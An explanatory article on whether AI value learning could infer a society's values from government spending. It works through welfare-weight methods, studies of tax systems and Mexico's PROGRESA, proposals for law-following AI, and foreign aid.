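# Should AI systems infer a society's values from what its government spends?

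## What does it mean to infer a society's values from its budget?

A government budget is a plan for raising and spending public money over a set period, usually a year. Money spent on one purpose cannot be spent on another, so politicians, journalists and economists often read a budget as evidence of what a government values. Some also read it as evidence of what a whole society values. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, need a source from which a system could learn what people want. Budgets are a possible source because they record public decisions on many subjects in numerical form.

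Foreign aid is a useful test case. Only the people who pay for it, not its recipients, can vote on the government that sends it, so the amount looks like a measure of how much one population cares about another. The usual figure is official development assistance (ODA), which covers government aid to developing countries and is kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich states.

### A political saying

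The everyday version of the inference is a line that Joe Biden, the former US president, attributes to his father: "Show me your budget and I will tell you what you value." In August 2012 Biden claimed to have been using the line for 30 years, but the earliest printed use in an online collection of dated examples, *Show me your budget and I'll tell you what you value*, is from June 2007, when the Philadelphia Jewish Voice published remarks by Biden, then a senator running for president.

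Speakers have applied the line to different subjects. In *Statement from President Joe Biden on the Republican Study Committee Budget*, Biden (2024) applied it to the other party, whose proposal "shows what Republicans value". In *Remarks by President Biden on His Budget for Fiscal Year 2024*, Biden (2023) used it to introduce his administration's own plan. A March 2022 tweet archived by Vote Smart (2022) said the budget sends the message that "we value fiscal responsibility", where "we" could mean the administration or the country. In 2013, an official of the US Department of Veterans Affairs referred explicitly to the country, citing the budgets of recent Congresses and of the president as proof that "America cares about their veterans". Opponents accept the principle too. The House Budget Committee (2023) quoted the line and added "He's right" in a press release attacking Biden's spending.

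Inferring a society's values from its budget takes two steps. The first is to infer the priorities of the people who wrote the budget, which is fairly safe for a party's own proposal, allowing for some showmanship. The second is to infer the values of everyone those people govern. This step needs an enacted budget, since a proposal reflects only its sponsors' priorities. But an enacted budget is written by hundreds of people who wanted different things, which makes the first step less safe.

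### Values, preferences and beliefs

Value learning means having an AI system infer what people value from data, instead of giving it a written goal. In one family of methods, inverse reinforcement learning, the system looks for the goal that would best explain an agent's observed behaviour. The data may show revealed preferences, which an observer infers from what someone chose when other options were available, or stated preferences, which people report when asked, as in a survey.

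Suppose a town council can afford only one of two projects. A flood wall would bring benefits worth $3 million to the Riverside district. A road would cost the same and bring benefits worth $5 million to the Hilltop district. The council builds the wall, so its revealed preference is for the wall over the road. If most residents had said in a survey that they wanted the road, that would be a stated preference of the residents, not of the council.

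To get from the choice to values, an analyst needs a social welfare function, a formula that scores outcomes for a whole society by combining the well-being of its members. A simple version uses gains in money as a stand-in for well-being. It multiplies each district's gain, G, by a welfare weight, w, which sets how much a gain to that district counts relative to the same gain elsewhere:

W = (w for Riverside × G for Riverside) + (w for Hilltop × G for Hilltop)

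The wall scores 3 times Riverside's weight and the road scores 5 times Hilltop's. If the council chose the project with the higher score, Riverside's weight must be at least 5/3 of Hilltop's. A dollar of benefit in Riverside then counts at least as much as $1.67 in Hilltop. This is a small example of what economists call the inverse-optimum method, which assumes that a policy is the best available and calculates the weights that would make it so.

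These weights apply to money, and they could be different if benefits were measured in well-being. If Riverside is poor, a dollar might add twice as much to well-being there as in Hilltop. The wall would then bring six units of well-being and the road five, so a council that counted everyone's well-being equally would also have built the wall. The choice therefore may not show favouritism towards Riverside.

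The result also depends on what the council expected. If its engineers had forecast benefits of $6 million from the wall, equal weights on money would explain the decision, even if the forecast was wrong. So an observer has to distinguish values (what matters and how much) from beliefs about what a policy will do, and both from preferences over policies, which result from the two. Two legislators may care equally about children in poor countries but vote differently on an aid bill because one of them thinks that officials abroad will steal the money. Two others may vote for the same bill, one out of concern for the children and the other to win an ally.

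Economists call the difficulty of singling out one explanation from the data an identification problem. The council's choice of the wall fits at least three explanations: a preference for Riverside, equal concern for well-being, and an optimistic forecast.

### The chain from values to spending

The council example leaves out the citizens. In a national budget, many steps separate what citizens value from what the government does, and something can go wrong at each step.

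| From | To | What can break |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' values | Their policy preferences | People with the same values may disagree about what a policy does, or may not know how much the government already spends on it. |
| Policy preferences | Votes | A voter chooses a candidate or party with positions on dozens of subjects. Some adults stay at home, and children have no vote. |
| Votes | Legislators' bargains | Legislators have aims of their own, hear more from some groups than from others, and trade support on one subject for support on another. |
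| Legislators' bargains | Appropriations (laws that allow agencies to spend) | Deadlines, voting rules and last year's figures shape the amounts, and earlier laws have already committed part of the money. |
| Appropriations | Money spent | The executive may delay, redirect or withhold funds, and agencies may fail to spend them in time. |
| Money spent | Results | Prices, competence, corruption and luck affect what the money achieves. |

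The causes in this table run from top to bottom, so inferring values from a budget means reasoning from bottom to top. This is difficult because different causes can produce the same budget. A small aid budget could come from voters who do not care about foreigners, from voters who care but think aid fails, or from voters who never thought about it. It could also come from generous voters whose representatives gave up the aid money in exchange for a dam. To tell these cases apart, an analyst needs other records, such as opinion polls, roll-call votes or drafts of a bill, and the budget becomes only one piece of evidence among several.

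The middle rows involve what economists call an agency problem, which arises when someone who acts for others has different interests and cannot be fully monitored. Public choice, the study of how voters, politicians, officials and lobbies pursue their own aims under political rules, deals mainly with these rows. Social choice, the formal study of how individual preferences or judgments can be combined into collective ones, raises a doubt about the top of the table. Citizens disagree, so even if every legislator were a faithful agent, there might be no single set of collective values to infer.

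The bottom row matters because people mostly value the results of spending rather than the spending itself. Nobody wants a large vaccine budget for its own sake. So an analyst who wants to infer welfare weights from spending has to know what the decision-makers expected the money to achieve. Using the actual results instead would make every failed programme look like a sign of indifference to its goal.

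### The case for the inference

Despite these difficulties, there is a reasonable case for inferring values from spending. A country that sends a billion dollars to the poor abroad gives up something else it could have bought, whereas a person who tells a pollster that they care about the poor abroad gives up nothing. Spending therefore helps exclude sentiments that people hold only when they don't have to sacrifice anything for them. This reasoning applies better to a country than to its legislators, who do not pay for programmes out of their own pockets. They give up the credit for some other project, or the goodwill of voters who dislike taxes.

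Survey respondents can rate health, defence and schools all "very important", but a budget also forces a government to compare them, because it cannot fund all three to everyone's satisfaction. Welfare weights are relative, so the analyst needs data on relative amounts. Borrowing weakens this argument, because it lets a legislature put off some choices between programmes by passing the cost to later taxpayers. The House Budget Committee put US debt at a record 120 percent of the economy and cited a projection of 220 percent in thirty years. Totals can also mislead. A country may spend more on pensions than on vaccines simply because pensions are expensive, so where it puts the next dollar, or which line it cuts first, is a better clue to its priorities.

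Budgets also have broader coverage than polls. A poll samples some people on a few subjects, whereas a budget reaches nearly everyone through taxes and services and comes out every year in roughly comparable categories. This makes budgets attractive for a machine learning system, which needs many examples. But a budget can affect people without reflecting their views. Children and resident foreigners, for example, are affected as much as anybody but had no vote in it.

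The last argument is procedural: a legislature has the standing to decide how to combine the values of people who disagree, while a researcher who picks a formula imposes a judgment that nobody asked for. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, make this argument for law in general. They describe legal rules as "society's best attempt to resolve disagreements" and contrast the public process that produces them with the private one AI companies use to write rules for their models.

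However, proper procedure gives a budget authority more readily than it makes the budget good evidence of what citizens value. A jury's verdict binds the parties even when the jury got the facts wrong. Similarly, a properly enacted budget can bind every official in the country and still be a poor measure of citizens' values. Whether a budget's democratic origin is reason enough for it to guide an AI system is a separate question. Cost, comparison, coverage and procedure make a budget a serious decision by people entitled to make it. To infer citizens' values from that decision, there must also be some mechanism that makes it follow what citizens want.

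### Proposals to learn values from law and policy

The nearest existing proposal includes such a mechanism, though it concerns law and policy as a whole rather than spending in particular. In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Humans through Public Policy*, Nay and Daily (2022) start from the problem that nobody can write down how an AI system should rate every action in every situation, so the system would have to learn the ratings from data about human values in many contexts. They argue that democratic policy-making produces such data, because statutes, regulations and precedents "synthesize citizens' preferences" over actions in many circumstances. There is a lot of this data. Members of the 2019 to 2021 US Congress introduced 20,253 bills, and Nay and Daily estimate that the federal government produces about a million pages of bills and regulations a year.

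Their demonstration used stock portfolios. Each day their system picked out the pending bills relevant to each US public company and predicted whether each bill would help or hurt the company, how significant the bill was and how likely it was to pass. They sorted the bills by party and built a portfolio for each party, buying shares in the companies its bills would help and betting against those they would hurt. In a simulation of 2016, the Republican portfolio did better than the Democratic one before the election and especially just after it, when Republicans had won the presidency and kept Congress. In 2020, when the system ran in real time, the Democratic portfolio pulled ahead in March, and Democrats won in November.

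Two elections are a small sample, but they support the claim that a machine can work out from the text of bills who stands to gain or lose. This is knowledge of what policies do, and the demonstration did not test whether the bills expressed citizens' values. Nay and Daily claim only "comprehension" for their system, meaning good performance on new examples of a task it was trained for. They reserve "understanding" for the ability to apply what it learned to new tasks. Machines have since become much better at reading law, and reading the record is no longer the main obstacle. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that in 2022 OpenAI's model GPT-3.5 never got above a B in law school exams, and that by 2025 the company's later model o3 was getting several A+ grades. In a footnote, Nay and Daily grant that policy leaves out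 many important human values and that democratic policy-making is imperfect, but add that it "may be the best approach available".

Nay (2023), in *Law Informs Code*, separates an AI system's alignment with its user from its alignment with society, because a system that serves one person faithfully may harm others. Contracts and professional duties are the model for the first, and public law is the model for the second. Aligning a system with society requires someone to settle whose views count, how to find out what they are and how to combine them. Nay sees no agreed method for doing this from scratch. Surveys of moral judgments have no authority and soon go out of date, and philosophers do not agree on a theory that a developer could install instead. Democratic law already provides rough answers to all three questions, and legislatures keep revising it.

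Nay relies on the legal scholar Richard McAdams for the link between citizens and law. Legislators benefit from passing laws that match public attitudes and risk their jobs if they misjudge those attitudes. A statute is therefore "a handy aggregation of the polling data" that the legislators used, weighted by their expert sense of which polls to trust. Nay considers statutes better evidence than polls, which omit local questions, cover only mainstream issues and give results that change with the wording of the questions.

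The case for inferring values from budgets depends on voters punishing legislators who misread them, which is more likely on some subjects than on others. A legislator who misreads the public on pensions may lose their seat. On a subject that few voters follow, a wrong guess carries little risk, so the statute or spending line is weak evidence of what voters think. Foreign aid may well be such a subject.

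Nay also recognises that laws express different kinds of things. A ban on employment discrimination may express an attitude, while a ban on using a phone at the wheel may express a belief that this is dangerous. A rule about which side of the road to drive on expresses neither and only helps people coordinate. Anyone learning values from law would first have to tell these kinds apart. The same is true of a budget, since spending on flood defences may reflect a forecast as much as a priority.

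In *Law Informs Code*, Nay concedes that law partly reflects "historically contingent political power" and is "not a perfect aggregation of citizen preferences". Polarised legislatures could make the aggregation worse. Nay calls for less regulatory capture and illegal lobbying, and for research on how much weight each body of law deserves as an expression of public views, with allowance for groups whose views the law has left out. Nay still holds that law, properly interpreted, is the most legitimate source of societal values that a computer could use, but that does not guarantee its accuracy.

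Nay acknowledges that public law consists more of prohibitions than of positive instructions, so it is unclear how much an AI system could learn from it about which goals to pursue for society. Budgets seem to help fill this gap, because an appropriation is a decision to do something and specifies an amount. But a budget lacks much of what helps people interpret law. Judges give reasons, and courts can settle disputes over what a statute means, whereas no court rules on whether a country's aid budget expresses compassion, strategy or habit.

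### Law as a constraint on AI

Most of the work on law and AI alignment from 2025 and 2026 gives the law a smaller role than Nay does. *Law-Following AI* (2025) proposes that AI agents, systems able to carry out computer tasks as well as human experts, should be loyal to the people they work for "only within the bounds of the law". It contrasts them with AI henchmen, which break the law whenever doing so serves the people they work for. The article describes law as "a set of normative constraints". A later analysis, *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), also describes the core of the proposal as a duty to refuse illegal acts, even when they would benefit the people the agent works for.

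At the workshop that followed, O'Keefe and colleagues explicitly distinguished law-following from value learning. They present law-following as an alternative to value-alignment, which they define as giving AI agents moral limits, beyond those in law, that their principals cannot override. They concede that law is "not a complete guide to moral behavior" but prefer it for its democratic legitimacy, short list of authoritative sources, relative precision, and procedures for settling disputes. These advantages don't depend on law accurately reflecting what people value, and an AI system can obey an appropriations act without inferring why the legislature passed it.

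Kolt and colleagues, who survey the whole field, sometimes come close to Nay's view, for example when they write that democratic publics indirectly choose the values that govern them and "instantiate those values in law". Their main position is more cautious. They treat compliance with law as a "lower bound" for safe and ethical AI, and say that law "encodes only a small subset of a community's values". Their hard cases include taxation, the revenue side of a budget. They ask whether AI systems should uphold tax laws that harm most of the population but go unchallenged, or laws that mainly harm a minority too weak to change them. For a system that only obeys the law, the question is when to comply. A system that learned values from the same tax code would face a worse problem, because it could conclude that the society wanted the harm.

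A third approach borrows the way judges reason. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares an AI model drawing on its training data with a judge drawing on precedent. Both look for a pattern in past decisions and extend it to a new case. Sometimes several rules fit the precedents equally well, and in Caputo's account the judge then chooses among them by appeal to considerations such as justice, equity, policy or principle. Similarly, an analyst has to assume something about the council's aims or its forecasts before inferring a welfare weight from its decision about the flood wall.

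## How can values be calculated from a policy?

The council's decision to build a flood wall put only a lower limit on Riverside's welfare weight, because the council had just two options. When a government can divide money in any proportion, economists can use the inverse-optimum method to calculate an exact ratio of weights if they know how much good the money does in each place.

### The value of the last dollar

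Suppose the council now has $10 million for clinics to divide between the two districts. Let R stand for Riverside and H for Hilltop, x for the money a district gets, and B for the benefit to its residents, measured in dollars. The council tries to make the following sum as large as it can:

W = (wR × BR) + (wH × BH), where xR + xH = $10 million

Clinics have diminishing returns. The first one goes where the need is greatest, and each further dollar does a little less good than the one before. Economists call the benefit from one more dollar the marginal benefit, or MB. If the council moves a dollar from Hilltop to Riverside, W rises by wR × MBR and falls by wH × MBH. While the gain is larger than the loss, the council should keep moving money to Riverside, and if the loss is larger it should move money back. It has found the best split when the two are equal:

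wR × MBR = wH × MBH

Rearranging gives the ratio of the weights:

wR / wH = MBH / MBR

A district therefore has a high weight if its last dollar does little good, because the council kept spending there when the same dollar would have done more good elsewhere. Only the ratio of the weights matters, since doubling both would not change any decision. The weights in this example apply to benefits measured in money. The same equation can compare citizens with foreigners if a government spends on both.

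The equation holds only if the council was free to move money in either direction. If the council gave Hilltop nothing, the analyst can again calculate only a limit on the weights, not an exact ratio. If state law had reserved $6 million for Riverside, the split might reflect the law rather than the council's priorities.

### One budget, several sets of weights

Say the council gives Riverside $6 million and Hilltop $4 million. To get weights from these amounts, the analyst needs a formula for the benefits. A common choice is B = k × ln(x), where ln is the natural logarithm, x is the district's funding in millions of dollars, and k measures how useful clinics are there. The marginal benefit is then k divided by x. If k is 6 in Hilltop, the last dollar there brings $1.50 of benefit (6 divided by 4). The table shows how the weights change under different assumptions about Riverside.

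| Usefulness of clinics in Riverside (k) | Benefit of the last dollar in Riverside | Benefit of the last dollar in Hilltop | Riverside's weight relative to Hilltop's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $1.00 | $1.50 | 1.5 |
| 9 | $1.50 | $1.50 | 1.0 |
| 18 | $3.00 | $1.50 | 0.5 |

The council spent the same money in every row. If clinics are equally useful in both districts, the council favours Riverside, since with equal weights it would have spent $5 million in each. If clinics are three times as useful in Riverside, the council is biased against Riverside, even though Riverside gets most of the money. With equal weights, the council would have spent $7.5 million there.

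The algebra shows why. Putting k/x into the equation for the best split gives:

(wR × kR) / (wH × kH) = xR / xH = 1.5

The spending determines only the product of weight and usefulness, so an analyst can raise one and lower the other without making the fit any worse. This identification problem arises even when one council with one set of aims controls all the money, so it doesn't depend on voters, parties or whether clinic builders in Riverside lobbied for the larger share. A machine that tries to infer a person's goals from behaviour has the same difficulty.

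The analyst needs a separate measurement of the benefits that the council expected, because even if the council repeated the split every year for 20 years, all three rows of the table would fit as well as before. A change that affects the benefits but not how much the council cares about anyone would also help. Suppose a new bridge brings Hilltop within reach of a large hospital, so that clinics there become less useful. A council that pays attention to benefits would shift money to Riverside. If the council doesn't, benefits probably had little to do with the original split, and weights calculated from them would be meaningless.

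### Highways

In *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy* (1976), the economist Daniel McFadden applied this kind of reasoning to how the California Division of Highways chose freeway routes. A freeway follows one route or another, so each decision resembles the choice between the wall and the road, and an analyst needs many decisions to estimate the weights precisely. McFadden tested what form of cost-benefit calculation the agency used, what value it implicitly put on indirect costs and benefits, and whether political factors influenced the routes.

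McFadden aimed to find a rule such that the agency "behaves as if it were following this decision rule". The words "as if" limit the claim, because a rule can predict an agency's decisions well even if no official there has ever thought of it. The method still assumes that the agency's decisions were consistent enough for one rule to fit them.

A more recent study of transport in the same state, *Political Preferences and the Spatial Distribution of Infrastructure* (Fajgelbaum, Gaubert and colleagues, 2023), estimates the preferences of voters and policymakers separately. It estimates voters' preferences from a referendum on California's planned high-speed railway, and policymakers' preferences by comparing the proposed station locations with possible alternatives. The locations are direct evidence only of the preferences of the policymakers who chose them.

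### Taxes in France and the United States

Taxes are harder to analyse than the clinics because people change how much they work when taxes change. The analyst needs a figure for this response, usually the elasticity of labour supply, which is the percentage by which people work more when take-home pay per hour rises by 1 percent.

*Tax-Benefit Revealed Social Preferences* (Bourguignon and Spadaro, 2005) applied the inverse-optimum method to the French tax and benefit system, using a 1995 household survey. A small tax rise on everyone above a certain wage would raise money from all of them, but some of that money would be lost because people close to that wage would work less. Under the best possible tax schedule, the welfare gained by sharing the net revenue among the whole population equals the welfare lost by the people who pay. The average weight given to people above that wage therefore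 depends on how much revenue the government keeps from each euro it takes from them.

Existing research on France put the elasticity at 0.1 to 0.2 for men and about 0.5 for married women, so Bourguignon and Spadaro tried both 0.1 and 0.5. With 0.1, all the weights were positive and fell as wages rose, much as one would expect of a government that wants to help the poor. With 0.5, and with health insurance contributions counted as a tax, the top 5 percent of earners had negative weights.

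A negative weight on top earners means that making them poorer counts as an improvement in itself. The revenue calculation produces a negative weight when top earners respond so strongly to a tax that lowering it would leave them better off and bring in more money for everybody else. A government that knew this and kept the tax anyway would have to want the rich to have less.

Bourguignon and Spadaro found that the negative weights disappeared if the elasticity was below about 0.35, or about 0.75 when they left out the health contributions. They also proved that, under mild conditions, an analyst can explain any tax system without negative weights by assuming that the government believes the elasticity is low enough. The French schedule could therefore come from a government that underestimates how much people respond to taxes, one that wants the rich to be poorer, or one that has no consistent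 goal. Bourguignon and Spadaro thought the last two most likely, and suggested that real tax schedules might owe more to political forces than to "some well defined social objective". If so, the equations would still produce weights, even though the government has none.

The main calculation also assumed that extra income does not by itself make people work less. Relaxing this assumption reduced the problem but did not remove it. Among single workers, the average weight of everyone above a given wage turned negative at about the 95th percentile instead of the 92nd.

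*Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights* (Hendren, 2020) uses a simpler derivation and all US income tax returns from 2012. Suppose that giving a dollar to people at a certain income costs the government g dollars once they have adjusted how much they earn, and let w be the weight placed on an extra dollar for them. Each dollar of public money spent on them then adds w/g to social welfare. If the tax schedule is the best available, w/g must be the same at every income, because otherwise the government could raise welfare by moving money from one group to another. The weights are therefore proportional to the costs. If taxes had no effect on behaviour, g would be 1 at every income and all the weights would be equal.

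Hendren estimated that giving a dollar to the lowest earners cost the government about $1.15, because some people changed their earnings to get a larger tax credit. Giving a dollar to the highest earners cost only about $0.65, because lower tax rates led them to earn more and pay tax on it. The weights on money therefore fell from 1.15 at the bottom to 0.65 at the top, a ratio of about 1.77. Hendren took the elasticities from earlier research, using 0.3 for most taxpayers and similar or lower figures for people on the tax credit. Using 0.1 or 0.5 instead of 0.3 changed the size of the gap in weights between rich and poor, but the poor still had the higher weights.

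Hendren meant the weights as exchange rates for comparing policies, not as a measure of what Americans value. By making taxes less progressive, the government could turn a dollar of benefit to the poor into about $1.77 for the rich. Reading the weights as values requires assuming that Congress knew these costs and chose the tax schedule it liked best. Hendren also points out that the weights are "not structural parameters", meaning that they depend on the economic setting, change as the government transfers money, and may not apply in another country. If workers became more sensitive to taxes, the weights could change even if no one's views about the poor did.

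### How Mexico ranked poor households

These tax studies sort people by income or wage, so they compare only the richer with the poorer. A programme that selects people on many characteristics provides more information. *What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025, *Review of Economic Studies*) develops a method for such programmes and applies it to PROGRESA, an anti-poverty programme that Mexico's federal government began in 1997. PROGRESA paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month, about $20 at the time, on condition that they went to the doctor regularly, sent their children to school, or both. Nearly all enrolled households met the conditions.

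Within poor villages, officials ranked households by a poverty score. They first classified each household as poor or not poor by its income per person. They then used a statistical formula to approximate that classification from characteristics such as family structure, indigenous language, occupation and housing materials. Finally, village meetings reviewed the list and changed the status of a few households.

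Björkegren and colleagues start from the value of enrolling one household, which they break down as follows:

value = w × (a + b1 × effect on consumption + b2 × effect on sick days + b3 × effect on missed school days)

Here w is the household's welfare weight. It can depend on the household's income and size, the age of its head, whether the head is indigenous, and whether the head finished middle school. The b terms are the weights on the outcomes. The constant a is the value of enrolling a household regardless of the effect on these outcomes. The researchers set it to 1 so they could measure the other weights against it.

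If every household costs the same to enroll, a policymaker should rank households by this value. The assumption is reasonable here, since 99.2 percent of the households studied qualified for payments within 25 pesos of the maximum. Every pair of households then provides an inequality like the one from the flood wall, because the household that ranks higher should have the higher value. The study covered 7,767 households, or about 30 million pairs, and no simple formula will satisfy all of them. The researchers therefore allow for random mistakes in the ranking or the measurements. They treat the list as a series of draws in which the remaining household with the highest value is the most likely to come next. A computer then finds the weights that make the actual order most probable.

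### Who gained from the transfers

The model needs an estimate of how much each household would gain, which is usually hard to get. PROGRESA is unusual because the government introduced it to villages in random order. Of the 506 villages in the evaluation, 320 joined in the summer of 1998 and the other 186 waited until 2000. Before the programme began, the two groups were statistically indistinguishable on a wide range of characteristics. Differences between them in November 1999, when surveyors visited the households, are therefore good evidence of the transfers' effects.

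On average, the programme raised household consumption by about 16 percent and reduced sick days among young children by 0.165 per child. It had little effect on missed school days. Björkegren and colleagues then estimated how these effects varied with household characteristics. For most households, the effect on consumption ranged from a fall of about 10 percent to a rise of nearly 50 percent. Consumption rose most among Indigenous households.

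These estimates supply the benefits that were missing in the clinic example, but they don't show how much the benefits influenced the ranking. One could still set every b to zero and explain the whole ranking by welfare weights. To rule this out, the researchers use an exclusion restriction, which assumes that some characteristics affect how much a household gains but not how much the policymaker cares about that household. They chose details of the age and sex of household members, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34 or of men aged 55 and over.

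Suppose two households have the same income, the same number of people and similar heads of household, but one has more women in their twenties and, according to the experiment, can expect a larger rise in consumption. By assumption, the two have the same welfare weight. If households with the larger expected rise tend to rank higher, the ranking must favour gains in consumption, and the size of that tendency gives the researchers the b terms. They can then find the welfare weights by comparing households that would gain about equally but differ in income, education or indigenous status. Household composition plays the same role here as the new bridge did in the clinic example.

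The assumption could be wrong. Björkegren and colleagues give the example of a policymaker who wants to help the needy, cannot observe need directly, and uses food consumption as a sign of it. An analyst who left the relevant characteristics out of the welfare weights might conclude that the policymaker valued everyone equally and cared about the programme's effect on food consumption, when in fact the policymaker cared about need and not about that effect. A researcher who is unwilling to exclude any characteristic from the welfare weights cannot separately identify the weights on people and on outcomes.

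### The weight on indigenous households

The researchers first ran the model without the estimated gains, which assumes that every household benefits equally. Indigenous households then had a weight 61 log points (about 83 percent) higher than that of other households with similar characteristics. (A log point is about 1 percent when differences are small.) When the researchers added the estimated gains, the weight on indigenous households was 17 log points (about 16 percent) lower than that of other households, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4 to 23 log points lower.

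PROGRESA is a real example of the bottom row of the clinic table. Indigenous households ranked high, but they would have ranked much higher if the programme had weighted every household's gains equally. Björkegren and colleagues calculated that equal welfare weights, combined with the outcome weights they had estimated, would have put indigenous households 199 log points ahead instead of 61. They write in *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (VoxDev, 2026) that critics who accused PROGRESA of ethnic favouritism "would not be seeing the full picture".

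The weights for other characteristics changed less. Even after allowing for the gains, the ranking implied higher weights for poorer and larger households. Households whose head had finished middle school had about half the weight of others.

Consumption had by far the largest weight of any outcome. For the average household, 55 percent of the programme's value came from enrolment itself, 45 percent from higher consumption and less than 1 percent from health and schooling, although official documents listed health and education among its goals. The weight on consumption is hard to interpret because families decide how to use the money. If policymakers trusted those decisions, they would value the transfer but put no extra weight on what families did with it. The large extra weight suggests that the policy was paternalistic. One explanation the researchers offer is that officials worried that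 parents were spending too little on their children, and so favoured households that would spend the money soon over those that would save it.

The negative weight on indigenous households depends on this large weight for consumption. When the researchers fixed the outcome weights in advance and gave consumption a much smaller one, the weight on indigenous households was positive again, though usually smaller than the ranking alone would suggest. It was also positive when they measured consumption in pesos instead of logarithms. A logarithmic measure counts an extra peso for more in a household that consumes little, so the choice of measure is partly a choice about how to measure well-being. When the researchers used only each household's eligibility, not its exact rank, the weight on indigenous households was positive but barely distinguishable from zero.

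The estimate also changed between drafts. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, put the weight on indigenous households 11.7 percent below that of others and presented this as the main finding. The published abstract claims only that the programme did not give them a higher weight, which fits the evidence better. Much of the apparent favouritism towards indigenous households disappears once the calculation gives value to their larger gains in consumption, but whether the remaining difference in weight is positive or negative depends on choices that the experiment cannot settle.

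### A new formula and a survey

In 2003 the Mexican government expanded the programme and changed the poverty score to give more priority to older and smaller households. Björkegren and colleagues applied the new score to the same 7,767 households, with the same estimates of who gained. They also surveyed 429 Mexican residents in 2023, asking which kinds of household should receive transfers. Respondents chose repeatedly between households as the amounts changed, which showed the point where they no longer preferred one to the other. The table gives the resulting weights in logarithms, so 0.062 is about 6 percent.

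| Characteristic | 1999 score | 2003 score | Residents in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | −0.174 | +0.062 | +0.065 |
| Income (logarithm) | −0.190 | −0.072 | −0.071 |
| Each additional household member | +0.104 | +0.086 | +0.015 |
| Each year of the head's age | −0.016 | −0.001 | +0.004 |
| Head finished middle school | −0.727 | −0.416 | −0.065 |

Under the new formula, the weight on indigenous households became slightly positive. This may be a side effect of the stated change, which concerned age and household size, so it doesn't show that officials had come to care more about indigenous people. The estimated weight on consumption also fell by more than half, from 6.07 to 2.23. With less weight on consumption, the larger gains of indigenous households explain less of their high rank, so a higher welfare weight has to account for more of it.

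The 2003 weights on indigenous status and income are almost identical to the residents' answers, but this may be a coincidence, because the confidence interval for the 2003 weight on indigenous households runs from 0.005 to 0.196 and the interval for the residents' weight on income includes zero. The 2003 score implies a weight on education more than six times the residents'. Björkegren and colleagues describe the 1999 weights as similar to the residents' preferences. The weights on income, household size and education do have the same direction, but the amounts differ a good deal, and for indigenous households even the direction differs. Residents also cared more about children's health than the 1999 score implied.

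The survey took place 24 years after the first set of weights and 20 years after the second. By then some 1990s voters had died, and some respondents would have been children when the programme began. A difference between the 1999 score and the 2023 answers could mean that officials ignored the public, or that the public changed its mind. The survey also covered a different group from PROGRESA, which ranked families with children in poor villages, and the researchers warn that their weights may not hold for the rest of Mexico. The survey shows how one could check a policy against stated preferences, but not whether PROGRESA matched what Mexicans wanted when it began.

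### Values that may belong to nobody

Björkegren and colleagues describe their results as values "consistent with" the policy. They mean that these weights would best explain the ranking of households if someone had known the estimated gains, had cared only about these outcomes, and had tried to rank households accordingly. Perhaps nobody in the Mexican government met these conditions.

Officials set up the ranking before the first villages joined in 1998, so they could not have known the estimates of who gained, which come from a survey in late 1999. They may have had their own ideas about who would benefit. If they expected all households to gain equally, their high ranking of indigenous households would reflect a real preference for them, and the positive weight would be closest to the officials' own thinking.

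The people who built the score were trying to predict which households were poor, so a characteristic could raise a household's score simply because it helped the prediction. Speaking an indigenous language might have counted for this reason, without anyone deciding how much indigenous people's welfare should matter. The model turns a statistical association into a welfare weight even if no one made a moral judgment.

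The analyst chooses which characteristics and outcomes to include. If officials were biased against a racial group and the analyst left race out, the bias could show up as a preference about income, because income and race are correlated. Leaving out an outcome also amounts to assuming that the policymaker doesn't value it or that the programme doesn't affect it. For example, PROGRESA families invested some of their money for the long term, and officials may have cared about that. Families also shared money with neighbours who were not enrolled. If some kinds of household shared more than others, officials might have ranked them higher to help those neighbours, but the experiment could not measure such differences.

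Björkegren and colleagues note that the method also works when several parties arrive at an allocation through deliberation, so no one needs to have made the decision as a whole. The equations still return one set of weights, as they would for a single official, even if each participant wanted something else. These weights describe the compromise, and possibly nobody would defend them.

The calculation is still useful. VoxDev describes it as a "value audit" that officials could run on a proposal before adopting it, or that a local charity could bring to a public hearing on vaccine distribution. An official who learns that a scoring rule gives indigenous households a lower weight can say this was unintended and change the rule. The audit is worth doing because a policy's implied values can differ from the values of the people responsible for it. An AI system that treated the implied weights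 as what those people wanted would learn the errors that an audit is supposed to catch.

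## What does foreign aid imply about the value placed on foreigners?

The calculations for France, the United States and Mexico compared citizens of the same country, while foreign aid allows a comparison between citizens and foreigners. In May 2002 the singer Bono and the US treasury secretary, Paul O'Neill, toured Africa together and disagreed in public about aid. Bono wanted rich countries to give more, while O'Neill argued that waste and corruption had kept much existing aid from reducing poverty. Kopczuk, Slemrod and Yitzhaki (2002), in *Why World Redistribution Fails*, treat these positions as two explanations for low aid. Rich countries may care little about people in poor ones, or they may expect the money to be wasted. They then calculate how indifferent or pessimistic the United States would have to be to explain how little aid it gives.

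### A tax on the whole world

A third explanation is that taxes make people work less. Even a government that cared equally about everyone on earth might give little aid if raising the money did too much damage at home. Kopczuk and colleagues tested this first, with a simulation of 118 countries that contain about 93 percent of the world's population. They gave each country a spread of earning abilities that reproduced its actual average income and inequality. Each simulated government then chose a flat tax rate and a cash grant, the same for every resident, to make this sum as large as possible:

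W = Σ U^(1−v) / (1−v)

Here U is one person's well-being, and v sets how strongly the government favours people who are worse off. If v is zero, the government adds up everyone's well-being. The main results use a v of 2. The economists also assumed people respond strongly to taxes, with an elasticity of 1. That is at the high end of the estimates and makes redistribution look expensive.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 if everyone consumes the same amount to 1 if one person consumes everything. The world's Gini coefficient was 0.69 when each country redistributed only among its own residents. It would have been 0.695 with no taxes anywhere, so national redistribution had almost no effect on world inequality.

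Kopczuk and colleagues then replaced the governments with a single planner who counted everyone in the world equally. The planner chose a tax rate of 62 percent and paid every person $3,112 a year, more than the average income in 73 of the countries. People worked less than half as much as before, but the Gini coefficient fell to 0.25. The average American sent $16,432 a year abroad. The planner redistributed this much despite the lost work, so the damage done by taxes cannot explain why real aid is so low.

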